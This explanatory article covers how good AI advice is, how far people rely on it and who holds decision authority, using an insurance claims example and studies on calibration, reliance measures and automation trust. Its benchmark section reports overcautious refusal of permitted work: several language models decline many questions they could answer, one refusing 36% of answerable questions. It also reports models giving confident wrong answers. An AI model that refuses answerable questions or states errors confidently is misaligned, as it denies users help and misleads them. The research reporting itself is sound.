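# Knowledge quality, human reliance on AI outputs and delegated decision authority

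## What are knowledge quality, reliance and decision authority?

When an AI system advises a person on a decision, knowledge quality is how good the advice is, reliance is how far the person follows it, and decision authority is the right to decide. In a well-run organisation the three tend to increase together, because people consult good advisers more often and eventually let them make decisions. They can also vary independently. For example, an accurate system may go unused, and a person who must sign every decision may have no influence on any of them.

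Suppose a claims officer at an insurance company is reviewing a householder's £4,000 claim for a water-damaged floor. Her screen shows the claim form, photographs and an AI system's recommendation to refuse the claim, with 90% confidence, because the damage looks like a slow leak and the policy covers only sudden ones. A link opens the relevant policy clause. The officer can pay or refuse the claim, and her choice becomes the company's decision when she signs it.

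### What the output is worth, and what she does with it

*Knowledge quality* is how well a system's outputs support a given decision. Accuracy, the share of recommendations that turn out right, is the obvious part of it, but it is hard to measure. A claimant may appeal a mistaken refusal but almost certainly won't appeal a mistaken payment, so the company learns about mistaken refusals much faster.

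The quality of a confidence figure, such as the 90% on the screen, depends on its calibration and resolution. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence, so the system should be right on about nine in ten of the claims it marks 90%. *Resolution* is how well stated confidence separates the cases a system gets right from those it gets wrong. A system that shows 80% on every claim, and is right on 80% of them, has perfect calibration but no resolution, so its confidence doesn't help the officer decide which files to open. Quality also depends on coverage, since the system may be useless on antique clocks, and on whether she can check the sources, as she can with the link to the clause. It depends too on how much the output adds to what she already knows. *Overlap* is the share of the system's evidence that the human already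 has. If the system has processed only the form and photographs on her desk, its agreement with her is fairly weak confirmation. The same recommendation is more useful to her if the system has also processed weather records and ten years of plumbers' invoices.

The officer's trust in the system is separate from her reliance on it. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004), defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, measured by how far the officer's decision follows the output. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that a person with little trust in a system may still have to rely on it, as the officer does if her manager counts overrides.

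Attitude questionnaires can even predict the opposite of what people do. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a scale of complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on the scale detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. The scale measured a general disposition, and trust in a particular system may well relate to behaviour differently, but the result is a reason to be wary of inferring reliance from a survey.

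If the officer reads the clause, studies the photographs, agrees with the output and refuses the claim, she has relied on the output. If she refuses the claim without weighing the file, because the system is usually right, she has also deferred to the system, though the company's log will show the same entry in both cases. *Deference* means adopting another's judgement because it is theirs, instead of weighing the matter oneself.

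*Appropriate reliance* means distinguishing right advice from wrong, then following the right advice and rejecting the wrong. *Over-reliance* is accepting wrong advice and *under-reliance* is rejecting right advice. Distinguishing right advice from wrong matters because, as Raees and Papangelis observe, a person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will score well but is only complying.

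Someone with partial skill at spotting a system's errors can still make worse decisions than someone who accepts every recommendation. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system is right on 90 of 100 claims. An officer who follows every recommendation gets 90 right. A more careful colleague follows 81 of the 90 right recommendations and rejects 6 of the 10 wrong ones. She can discriminate, since she accepts 90% of the good advice and only 40% of the bad, but she gets only 87 decisions right. Each claim can only be paid or refused, so an override helps when the advice was wrong and hurts when it was right. Overriding therefore improves her total only if more than half of the recommendations she rejects are wrong, and only 6 of her 15 were. *Complementarity* means that human and system together decide better than either does alone. To achieve it, she would have to get more than 90 right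 and also beat her own unaided score.

### Whose decision it is

Who should decide is a separate question. The officer has *formal authority*, the recognised right to make the final decision, because the company attached that right to her job. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) treats such rights as norms of a relationship. For example, a boss may give an employee orders, but the employee may not give orders to the boss. This holds even when the employee knows far more about the work.

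*Real authority* is effective control over the decision, whoever signs it. Organisational economists have a formal model of the split between real and formal authority. An officer who signs two hundred recommendations a day without reading them keeps her formal authority but has lost real authority. The people who configured the system and set its threshold for refusal may now hold that real authority more than the system does. Earp and colleagues also stress that the AI provider is a third party to the interaction and shapes it.

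A company can also hand authority over on purpose. *Delegation* is giving a person or system the right to decide within a stated scope, with the option of taking that right back. The insurer might let the system pay claims under £500 without a signature, and withdraw the permission next month. *Human oversight* is a person's duty and ability to monitor, correct or stop a system's decisions. A company can easily assign the duty in writing, but the person also needs time, information and a way to stop the system. According to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by their junior and mid-level colleagues. That gives the senior engineers a duty, but they may not be able to keep up with the volume of changes. The same column uses Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone"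 for the person in a complex automated system who absorbs the blame when the system fails.

### From Fitts's list to misuse and disuse

The oldest systematic answer to who should do what leaves out most of these distinctions. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that sought a general way of "dividing responsibility between men and machines". *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the report's list of eleven statements. Six cover what humans did better than the machines of the day, including detecting faint light or sound, improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. The other five cover the machines' advantages, including speed, routine work, computation and doing many things at once. The list also credits humans with being better at storing very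 large amounts of information for long periods, which no longer holds. Fitts and his co-authors had warned that nobody could foresee what machines people would later build.

Read literally, the list is a rule for assigning each function to whichever party performs it better. It derives authority directly from quality, without considering the person who has to perceive that quality or act on it. Critics noticed that the rule also gives no answer when both parties do a task equally well or equally badly. Dekker and Woods argued in 2002 that it wrongly assumes fixed strengths and weaknesses, because automating one part of a job creates new ones in the person who does the rest. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory of which functions organisations actually automate, but don't claim that it can guide engineering decisions. On that reading, the list explains why the insurer bought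 the system but doesn't help the officer with the claim on her screen.

A scale replaced the either/or in 1978. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were reviewing how people control underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms from a distance, and their ten *levels of automation* became the standard way to grade how much a machine may do unasked. In the wording that later writers mostly use, level 1 leaves everything to the human. Four of the higher levels show how the scale works:

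- At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. This is the claims officer's arrangement.
- At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. If the officer is at lunch, the householder's claim fails.
- At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human.
- At level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the human.

The step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the person does nothing, and busy people often do nothing. The levels describe only formal authority. An officer at level 5 who approves every recommendation within two seconds has about as much real authority as one at level 7, and probably less than an attentive colleague at level 6. A single level is also too crude to describe a whole job. De Winter and Dodou recount that later researchers set separate levels for acquiring information, analysing it,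 deciding and acting. The insurer's system might collect weather records and estimate repair costs without asking anyone, while the decision to pay stays at level 5.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its vocabulary for what operators do with a machine once they have it, which neither the list nor the scale covers. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing automation. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and the mills lost much of the benefit.

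Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse largely to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the condition being detected is. Suppose the insurer adds a fraud detector that catches 90% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 10 claims in 1,000 are fraudulent, it flags 9 of them and about 50 honest ones, so roughly six flags in seven are false. An officer who stops reading the flags because most are false is responding sensibly, but she will miss the nine fraudulent claims the detector caught.

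They add a fourth term, *abuse*, to use, misuse and disuse. Abuse is when designers build automation and managers introduce it without due regard for its effects on human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever tasks remain. The officer's job may have come about this way, if the company automated the assessment first and then found that somebody still had to sign.

### The chain, and where it breaks

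Knowledge quality, reliance and decision authority are linked in sequence. A system has some actual quality. A person forms a view of that quality and relies on the output to some extent, and an outcome follows. Someone then decides how much authority the system should have, whether or not the outcomes support that decision.

Most of Lee and See's account concerns the first link, from actual to perceived quality. People form their view from three kinds of information: *performance* (what the automation does and how reliably), *process* (how it works) and *purpose* (why somebody built it). If an officer suspects that the company bought the system to cut payouts, no accuracy figure will resolve that doubt. Lee and See hold that trust should match capability, and they describe the match with the familiar terms calibration and resolution, but in a different sense that doesn't involve the system's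 stated confidence. Calibration is the fit between a person's trust and what the automation can do, and resolution is how finely that trust distinguishes levels of capability.

They add *specificity*, the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function or moment. Suppose the system is right on 95% of burst pipes and 60% of thefts, and the officer thinks it is right on 85% of her whole workload. Her estimate may be correct on average, but she will still tend to second-guess the system on burst pipes and follow it too readily on thefts.

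The second link runs from perceived quality to reliance. Lee and See borrow a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention shapes behaviour. Trust is the attitude in this sequence. Workload, effort and the operator's confidence in her own skill also affect the later steps. So the officer may rightly think the system is good and still overrule it repeatedly because she thinks she is better.

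Reliance can also fail to improve outcomes. If the system is poor, an officer who follows it will repeat its errors. If it is good but adds almost nothing to what the officer already knows, following it may change very few decisions, and the company may get little for its money.

The last link, from outcome to authority, is of a different kind because an outcome does not by itself give anyone the right to decide. Someone has to grant that right, and good results are at most a reason to do so, and may be an unclear one. If the officer signs everything, the record of her decisions is the system's record under her name, and the company cannot tell from it whether her signature adds anything. It might keep her for years as a safeguard that never operates, or remove her and discover that she had been catching the thefts.

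Most studies cover one link in the chain. Machine learning researchers measure actual quality. Psychologists and human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, supply the evidence on perceived quality and reliance, and experiments on human–AI teams extend that evidence to outcomes. Work on the last link is largely theoretical or legal: formal epistemologists ask when a better-informed source deserves deference, organisational economists ask who should hold the right to decide once people respond to incentives, and lawyers ask who is legally required to hold it. Even the middle of the chain, which is well studied, has less evidence than it appears to. Raees and Papangelis collected 729 search results going back to 2018 and kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Their strict criteria excluded papers that recorded only agreement with the AI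 or accuracy. Of the 22 studies, 20 used novices, so the best evidence on how a claims officer tells good advice from bad comes mainly from people without a claims officer's experience.

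## How are a system's knowledge and people's reliance on it measured?

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a system's knowledge, because one system can be more useful than another to the person it advises even when both are equally accurate. How often people agree with a system can also be a misleading measure of their reliance on it. For example, a claims officer can agree with a system on most claims even though its advice changed few of her decisions.

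### Scoring stated confidence

Suppose an insurer is choosing between two claims systems, Steady and Varied. Each gives the right recommendation on 80 claims in 100, and both are perfectly calibrated. Steady states 80% confidence every time. Varied states 95% confidence on 60 of the claims and gets 57 of them right, and it states 57.5% on the other 40 and gets 23 right.

The officer, working alone, is right 70% of the time on every group of claims. With Steady, her best policy is to follow every recommendation, which gets her 80 right. With Varied, she can follow the 60 confident recommendations and decide the other 40 claims herself, because her accuracy on those is 70% and Varied's is 57.5%. She then gets 57 + 28 = 85 right, and the five additional correct decisions come entirely from Varied's resolution.

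The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, combines calibration and resolution in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that each recommendation is right and the outcome, which is 1 if the recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. For a recommendation made with 95% confidence, the squared difference is 0.0025 if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong.

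The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected score of 0.21 if she says 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 if she says 100%.

In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

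Calibration error and resolution are computed by grouping the recommendations by stated confidence. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated confidence and the share it got right. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share right and the overall share right. Uncertainty is the overall share right multiplied by the overall share wrong, which is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both of the insurer's systems. Neither system has any calibration error. Steady has no resolution, so it scores 0.16. Varied has a resolution of about 0.034, which lowers its score to about 0.126.

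The uncertainty term complicates comparisons between systems of different accuracy. If a system goes from 80% to 90% right, this term falls from 0.16 to 0.09, so the system's Brier score can improve even if its confidence figures are no better.

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell gave a more general way to compare sources of information. One source is at least as informative as another if someone who doesn't know the truth could reproduce the second source's output by removing detail from the first or adding random noise to it. Statisticians call the degraded version a *garbling*. Blackwell proved that one source is at least as good as another for every rational user, whatever the stakes, exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. Varied ranks above Steady in this sense, because hiding Varied's confidence figures leaves a system that is right 80% of the time, like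 Steady (assuming that both make the same mix of mistaken payments and mistaken refusals).

Most pairs of sources can't be ranked this way. One fraud detector might catch nearly every fraud but flag many honest claims, while another flags few honest claims but misses many frauds. Neither is a garbling of the other, so the better choice depends on how bad it is to miss a fraud compared with wrongly accusing a householder, which a ranking by accuracy doesn't take into account.

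### What the advice adds

An adviser's user already has information of her own, and standalone accuracy ignores it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, start from the loss a person should expect if she has no information and takes the best single action, such as paying every claim. The *value of information* of a signal S, written v(S), is the largest reduction in that expected loss that S makes possible. If A is the system's output and H is what the human knows, the *marginal value* of the output is

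v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

This is the value of having both signals minus the value of the signal she already had. Suppose half of all claims deserve payment and the loss is the number of wrong decisions per 100. With no information, the insurer gets 50 wrong. The officer's own knowledge cuts that to 30, so v(H) is 20. Steady and Varied each cut it to 20 on their own, so v(A) is 30 for both. Combined with the officer's knowledge, Steady leaves 20 errors and Varied leaves 15. Steady's marginal value is therefore 10 and Varied's is 15, although the two systems have the same error count when each is tested alone.

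A system that is more accurate on its own can even be the worse adviser. Suppose that, out of 100 claims, one system is right on 72 and gives no useful confidence figures. Another is right on only 65, but it marks 30 claims on which it is right 95% of the time, and it is right on slightly more than half of the rest. The officer gets 72 claims right with the first system. If she follows the second on its 30 marked claims and decides the others herself, she gets about 77 right.

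Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of marginal to standalone value can take any value from zero upwards. The ratio is zero when the system only repeats what the officer already knows, however accurate the system is. It can be very large when two weak signals are useful only together. For example, a doctor's bedside observations and an AI system's reading of the laboratory tests might each be too weak to justify treating a rare disease, but strong enough when combined.

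An insurer has records of its officer's past decisions, even though it can't observe everything she knows. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses such records to measure a signal's value, defined as the improvement an ideal decision-maker could get by adding the signal to the agent's existing decisions. The same method can estimate how much the officer's decisions add to the system's predictions. Both estimates are upper limits because they assume that someone combines the information perfectly.

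### What current language models know, and when they abstain

Most people who consult a language model, an AI system that generates text, never see a probability. The model either answers or *abstains*, which means it declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge. A benchmark that counts only right answers rewards guessing over abstaining, because a guess is sometimes right.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 expert-level questions in areas such as law, health and business. The models had no search tools and were instructed to answer only if they were confident. The benchmark's index gives one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for an abstention or a partly right answer, then scales the total to run from −100 to 100. Its *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get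 fully right.

GPT-5, at its high setting, tied for the best accuracy at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about half of the questions wrongly. Claude 4.1 Opus had slightly lower accuracy, 36%, but answered only about 31% of the questions wrongly and ranked first, with an index of only 4.8. Just three models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by refusing every question.

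Scores have risen quickly since then. After the release of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, listed a top index of 33. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but came third on the index with 20. In September, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis listed that model first on the index with 44. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 and had the highest accuracy, 67%, which implies that it answered roughly a quarter of the questions wrong. Artificial Analysis has also introduced version 1.1 of the benchmark, so scores from different dates may not be strictly comparable. The scores also come from models working from memory, and a claims system that can search the policy documents may do much better.

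The index penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer cost the insurer four times what a right one was worth, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right, and the ranking of models might change.

The best balance between answering and abstaining therefore depends on the use, and models with similar knowledge differ widely in how often they abstain. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both gave descriptions that matched the facts for 38.8% of the subjects. Llama gave false descriptions for 30.0% and Gemma for 58.7%, because Llama abstained more often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions in the same test, which makes a system safer but much less useful.

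*Know2Guess* (2026) separates useful abstentions from needless ones. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have declined. A single abstention rate would not distinguish a model that declines questions it can't answer from one that declines often regardless of the question.

Training can reduce confident errors without much loss of knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes rewarding a model for answering when it knows the answer and abstaining when it doesn't. Confident errors fell as training progressed, while accuracy on questions within the model's knowledge stayed about the same. This result comes from the model's developer and covers questions with a single short answer. Questions with no answer may be harder. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that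 models trained to reason at length failed to abstain on such questions, and suggests that these models may lack a basic ability to reason about uncertainty.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state their confidence in each answer, then scored the responses with the Brier score. The most accurate model did not have the best score, and several models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its actual chance of being right. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally improved scores, but newer models did not always do better. Two models beat the human tester, though this is a weak comparison if only one person was tested. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so larger models may score better partly because they answer more questions correctly.

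### Quality and use in information systems

Information-systems researchers, who study how organisations adopt and use software, linked quality to use long before these benchmarks existed. William DeLone and Ephraim McLean's 1992 model of information-system success, revised in 2003, became the standard account. In it, *information quality* covers how accurate, complete, timely and relevant to the task a system's output is. Information quality and the system's technical quality affect how much people use the system and how satisfied they are, which in turn affect the benefits to the organisation. The revised model also includes the quality of support services and how benefits can encourage further use.

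Richard Wang and Diane Strong took a similarly broad view of data quality in 1996, when they surveyed people who used data at work. Their account includes whether people can get, understand and believe the data, as well as whether it is accurate. Researchers in knowledge management later adapted DeLone and McLean's model to stores of expertise such as manuals, lessons from past projects and experts' answers. They use *knowledge quality* to mean how good that content is, including whether it comes with enough context for someone else to apply it.

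This work has two limits as evidence about AI advice. First, researchers usually measure quality by asking users to rate it, so the link they find is often between perceived quality and use. Second, they measure use, which is different from reliance. An officer who opens every recommendation and overrules most of them uses the system heavily but hardly relies on it.

### Comparing decisions before and after advice

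Psychologists measure reliance with the *judge-advisor* design. The judge makes a first decision, receives advice and then makes a final decision, and the experimenter compares the two decisions. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this design with an AI advisor. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes/no prediction and rated their confidence. They then read an AI system's prediction and explanation, picked out the highlighted features to show that they had read the explanation, and predicted again.

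When the decision is a number, the usual measure of reliance is the *weight of advice*, the change from a person's first estimate to their final one divided by the difference between the advice and the first estimate. If the officer first estimates a repair at £2,000, the system estimates £4,000 and she settles on £3,000, the weight is 0.5. The ratio can be extreme when the advice is close to her first estimate. If the system estimates £2,010 and she moves to £2,050, the weight is 5. If the advice equals her first estimate, the weight is undefined.

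Researchers therefore clean the data, and their choices affect the results. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) drops cases where the gap is under five units and limits each weight to between 0 and 1. This gives an average weight of 0.41 for advice from a personal AI system and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. When the paper instead fits one weight to all the forecasts pooled, both are 0.55, so two studies could differ by that much only because they used different formulas. The weight also doesn't measure whether the judge was wise to move toward the advice.

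The two simplest measures for yes/no decisions are the *agreement fraction* and the *switch fraction*. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the advice, and the switch fraction is the share of first decisions that the judge changes after seeing the advice. Neither depends on whether the advice was right.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that do. *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right, and it is the share of those cases in which she switches to the right answer. *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases where she was first right and the advice was wrong, and it is the share in which she keeps her answer. Here is an invented example with 100 claims:

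| Officer's first decision | Advice | Claims | Her final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Right on all 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches on 12, so right on 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer on 8, so right on 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Wrong on all 10 |

Her relative AI reliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and her relative self-reliance is 8 out of 10, or 80%. She starts with 70 right decisions and ends with 80, the same number the system would have got right alone. Her final decision matches the advice on 84 claims, so her agreement fraction is 84%. But she had already reached the same decision on 70 of those claims, and the advice changed her mind on only 14.

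Both ratios leave out the 70 claims on which officer and system agreed from the start. Those claims can't show reliance, because an officer who studied the recommendation and one who ignored it would produce the same record. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases for this reason, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) does the same.

Including claims on which the officer already agreed with the advice can considerably change how much she appears to over-rely on it. If over-reliance means every final decision that matches wrong advice, she over-relied on 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations. But in ten of those 12 cases, she had made the same mistake before she saw the advice. Excluding those ten cases leaves ten wrong recommendations, of which she followed two.

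Leaving them out also has a drawback. An officer may stop looking into a claim because the system agrees with her, even though both have misjudged it, and neither ratio would reflect this effect.

### How much people follow and how well they choose

Someone who never switches to the AI's advice gets 100% on relative self-reliance and 0% on relative AI reliance, while someone who always switches gets the reverse. Someone who decides by coin toss gets about 50% on each. A reader who looks at only one ratio can therefore mistake a habit for good judgement. People show that they can tell right advice from wrong only if their two ratios add up to more than 100%.

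Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI system. When the AI gave no explanations, relative self-reliance was 72% and relative AI reliance was 30%. The researchers read the 72% as evidence that participants could recognise wrong advice. But participants switched to wrong advice in 28% of the relevant cases and to right advice in 30%, so they seem to have been reluctant to switch whether or not the advice was right.

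Other participants also saw which words had most influenced the AI system's prediction. Their relative AI reliance rose to 39%, while relative self-reliance stayed about the same at 69%. That suggests they were slightly better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, though the increase in relative AI reliance only just reached statistical significance. Neither group did significantly better with advice than without it. The system was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers had chosen the reviews so that it was right on only half, which made following its advice much less useful.

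A combined score can hide the same problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations raised its overall appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%), and the paper found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If a system is right more often than wrong, such a score can rise simply because people accept more of its advice.

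*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how much people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it. It defines a person's reliance level as how often she follows the AI system when its recommendation differs from her own. It then compares her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations and picks whichever is more likely to be right.

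In the example above, officer and system disagreed on 30 claims. Suppose the files contained enough clues to settle every one. The ideal decision-maker would follow the system on 20 of them, keep the officer's answer on 10, and get 90 claims right in total. The officer got 80, and the ten lost claims divide into two parts:

- **Loss from mis-reliance** comes from following the system too much or too little. She followed it in only 14 disagreements. Even if all 14 had been cases where the system was right, she would have scored 60 + 14 + 10 = 84, which is six short of the ideal.
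- **Discrimination loss** comes from following it in the wrong cases. Two of her 14 switches were to wrong advice, and avoiding them in favour of two right recommendations would have raised her from 80 to 84. This accounts for the other four claims.

Suppose a colleague with the same first answers follows the system in 20 disagreements, exactly the ideal number, but is right to do so in only 13. She scores 60 + 13 + 3 = 76. She loses no claims to mis-reliance and all 14 to poor discrimination. Telling her to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would not fix this.

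Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the largest gain that an ideal combination of human and system could make over the better of the two alone, which is 10 claims here. They also define over-reliance differently from most researchers, as following the system in too large a share of disagreements. By this definition, a person who follows it in the right share does not over-rely, even if they accept a lot of wrong advice.

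Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from the US law-school admission test. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI system. Guo and colleagues agree that participants followed it too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, which changes how one would try to improve the results.

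Lai and Tan found in a hotel-review experiment that the AI system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to detecting complementarity.

These losses depend on how much the ideal decision-maker could have known, which researchers have to estimate. If every case is unique, a method that fits the data perfectly will treat chance outcomes as predictable and count people's failure to predict them as a loss. Guo and colleagues used such a method to set an upper limit and checked their conclusions with a cruder version that groups similar cases. The framework also assumes that explanations derived from the case and the AI output add nothing for the ideal decision-maker, because they contain no information beyond what she already has (Blackwell calls this a garbling). Such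 explanations can help real people only by making that information easier to use.

### From the laboratory to ordinary work

Researchers have not settled on one measure of reliance. Among the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and 10 reported relative AI reliance. Ten studies judged only whether the final decision followed right advice and rejected wrong advice, and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two used a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues that classifies all eight combinations of first decision, advice and final decision, including those where the person and the system agree. Two studies can therefore report different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

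The participants were mostly novices, and seven of the studies simulated the AI system instead of building one. Twenty studies asked participants to decide before they saw the advice. This makes it possible to calculate the ratios, but it may change behaviour, because participants have to think about the case before they see the advice. The claims officer sees the recommendation alongside the file, so the log doesn't record her opinion before she saw it. To measure her reliance properly, the insurer would have to hide the recommendation on a sample of claims until she recorded a decision, and then find out which claims were decided correctly.

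Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models make measurement even harder. A long answer can be partly right, and a user may adopt only some of it. For advice about a career or a relationship, there may be no agreed right answer to score the user's decision against.

Ibrahim and colleagues also looked for over-reliance outside experiments. They used three language models to label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases where AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. They counted a report only if all three models agreed that people had relied on a system without adequate checking. Such reports made up a sustained share of the database over the past decade. The count can't be used to estimate how often people over-rely on AI, because people rarely file a report when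 following wrong advice causes no harm or when nobody notices the mistake.

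## Do people rely more on systems that are right more often?

On average, people rely more on a system that is right more often, but their reliance changes less than the system's accuracy. They usually can't observe accuracy directly. The claims officer sees a recommendation, and months later a few householders appeal, so she judges the system from what the company told her, what she expects of computers and the mistakes she happens to notice. Experiments that vary a system's accuracy suggest that people in her position often follow poor systems too much and good systems too little.

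### Aids that help and aids that harm

Human factors researchers call an aid's accuracy its *reliability*, and they varied it in experiments long before chatbots existed. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three experiments in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma judged whether slides of the terrain around a nearby army base showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids.

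Telling the students why the aid might err made them trust it and rely on it more, even when this was unwarranted. The explanation therefore corrected disuse of good aids but also encouraged misuse of bad ones.

In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled results from 20 studies to estimate how reliable an aid must be before it is worth having. They fitted a line relating an aid's reliability to the change in performance it produced. The line crossed zero at a reliability of about 70%. Below that point, people tended to do worse with the aid than without it.

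According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people rely less on an aid as its reliability falls, but below about 75% reliability they may keep relying on it when they would do better to ignore it. When an aid is more reliable than the people using it, they do better with it than alone, but worse than if they had followed it every time.

People therefore rely more on systems that are more reliable, but they adjust too little, so they over-rely on unreliable systems and under-rely on highly reliable ones. The 70% break-even figure is an average over particular tasks. An aid's break-even point should depend on how well the person does alone, and later experiments have found very different values for it.

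### What people have seen and what they have been told

Seeing a system make mistakes can make people less willing to use it, even when its advice is the best available. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this *algorithm aversion* in 2015. Their participants forecast outcomes such as how well business-school applicants would do on the course. Some first watched a statistical model make forecasts and saw the true results. Everyone then chose whether to base a bonus on the model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

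Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found what looks like the opposite in 2019 and called it *algorithm appreciation*. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received a numerical estimate as advice and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 in the first group and 0.30 in the second. National-security professionals discounted the algorithm's advice more than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered.

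The two results are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and Dietvorst's participants were also more willing to use the model if they had not seen it make forecasts. The studies also measured reliance differently. Dietvorst's participants had to let the model make a whole series of forecasts or make them all themselves, while Logg's could move their estimates part of the way towards the advice. In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This suggests some of the original aversion was reluctance to give up control and had little to do with accuracy.

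In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach asked participants to predict the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model. They varied both the accuracy they stated for the model and the accuracy participants observed. Both affected how often people agreed with the model and switched to its answer, and the effect of the stated accuracy depended on what people then observed. An insurer that announces 95% accuracy can therefore expect the claim to influence its officers at first, but the claim may lose its influence if they get clear feedback that contradicts it.

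Jackson Lu and colleagues (2025) combined the aversion and appreciation results in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies with over 80,000 participants. They found that people prefer AI to a human when they believe the AI is more capable at the task and don't think the task calls for treating someone as an individual. Otherwise, they tend to prefer the human. An officer might welcome a system that estimates the price of floorboards and resist one that decides whether a bereaved customer deserves an exception, even if both are equally accurate.

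The meta-analysis shifted the focus from whether people like algorithms to when they do. But it concerns *perceived* capability, and it compares AI with humans, not good AI with bad AI. People may reasonably choose the adviser they think is more capable but misjudge which one is.

### A system that gets steadily worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians notice when a system stops working. Their 48 participants included 18 final-year medical students and 19 resident physicians. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI system's recommendation for each. The researchers edited the recommendations by hand so that they were right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the next ten and none of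 the last ten.

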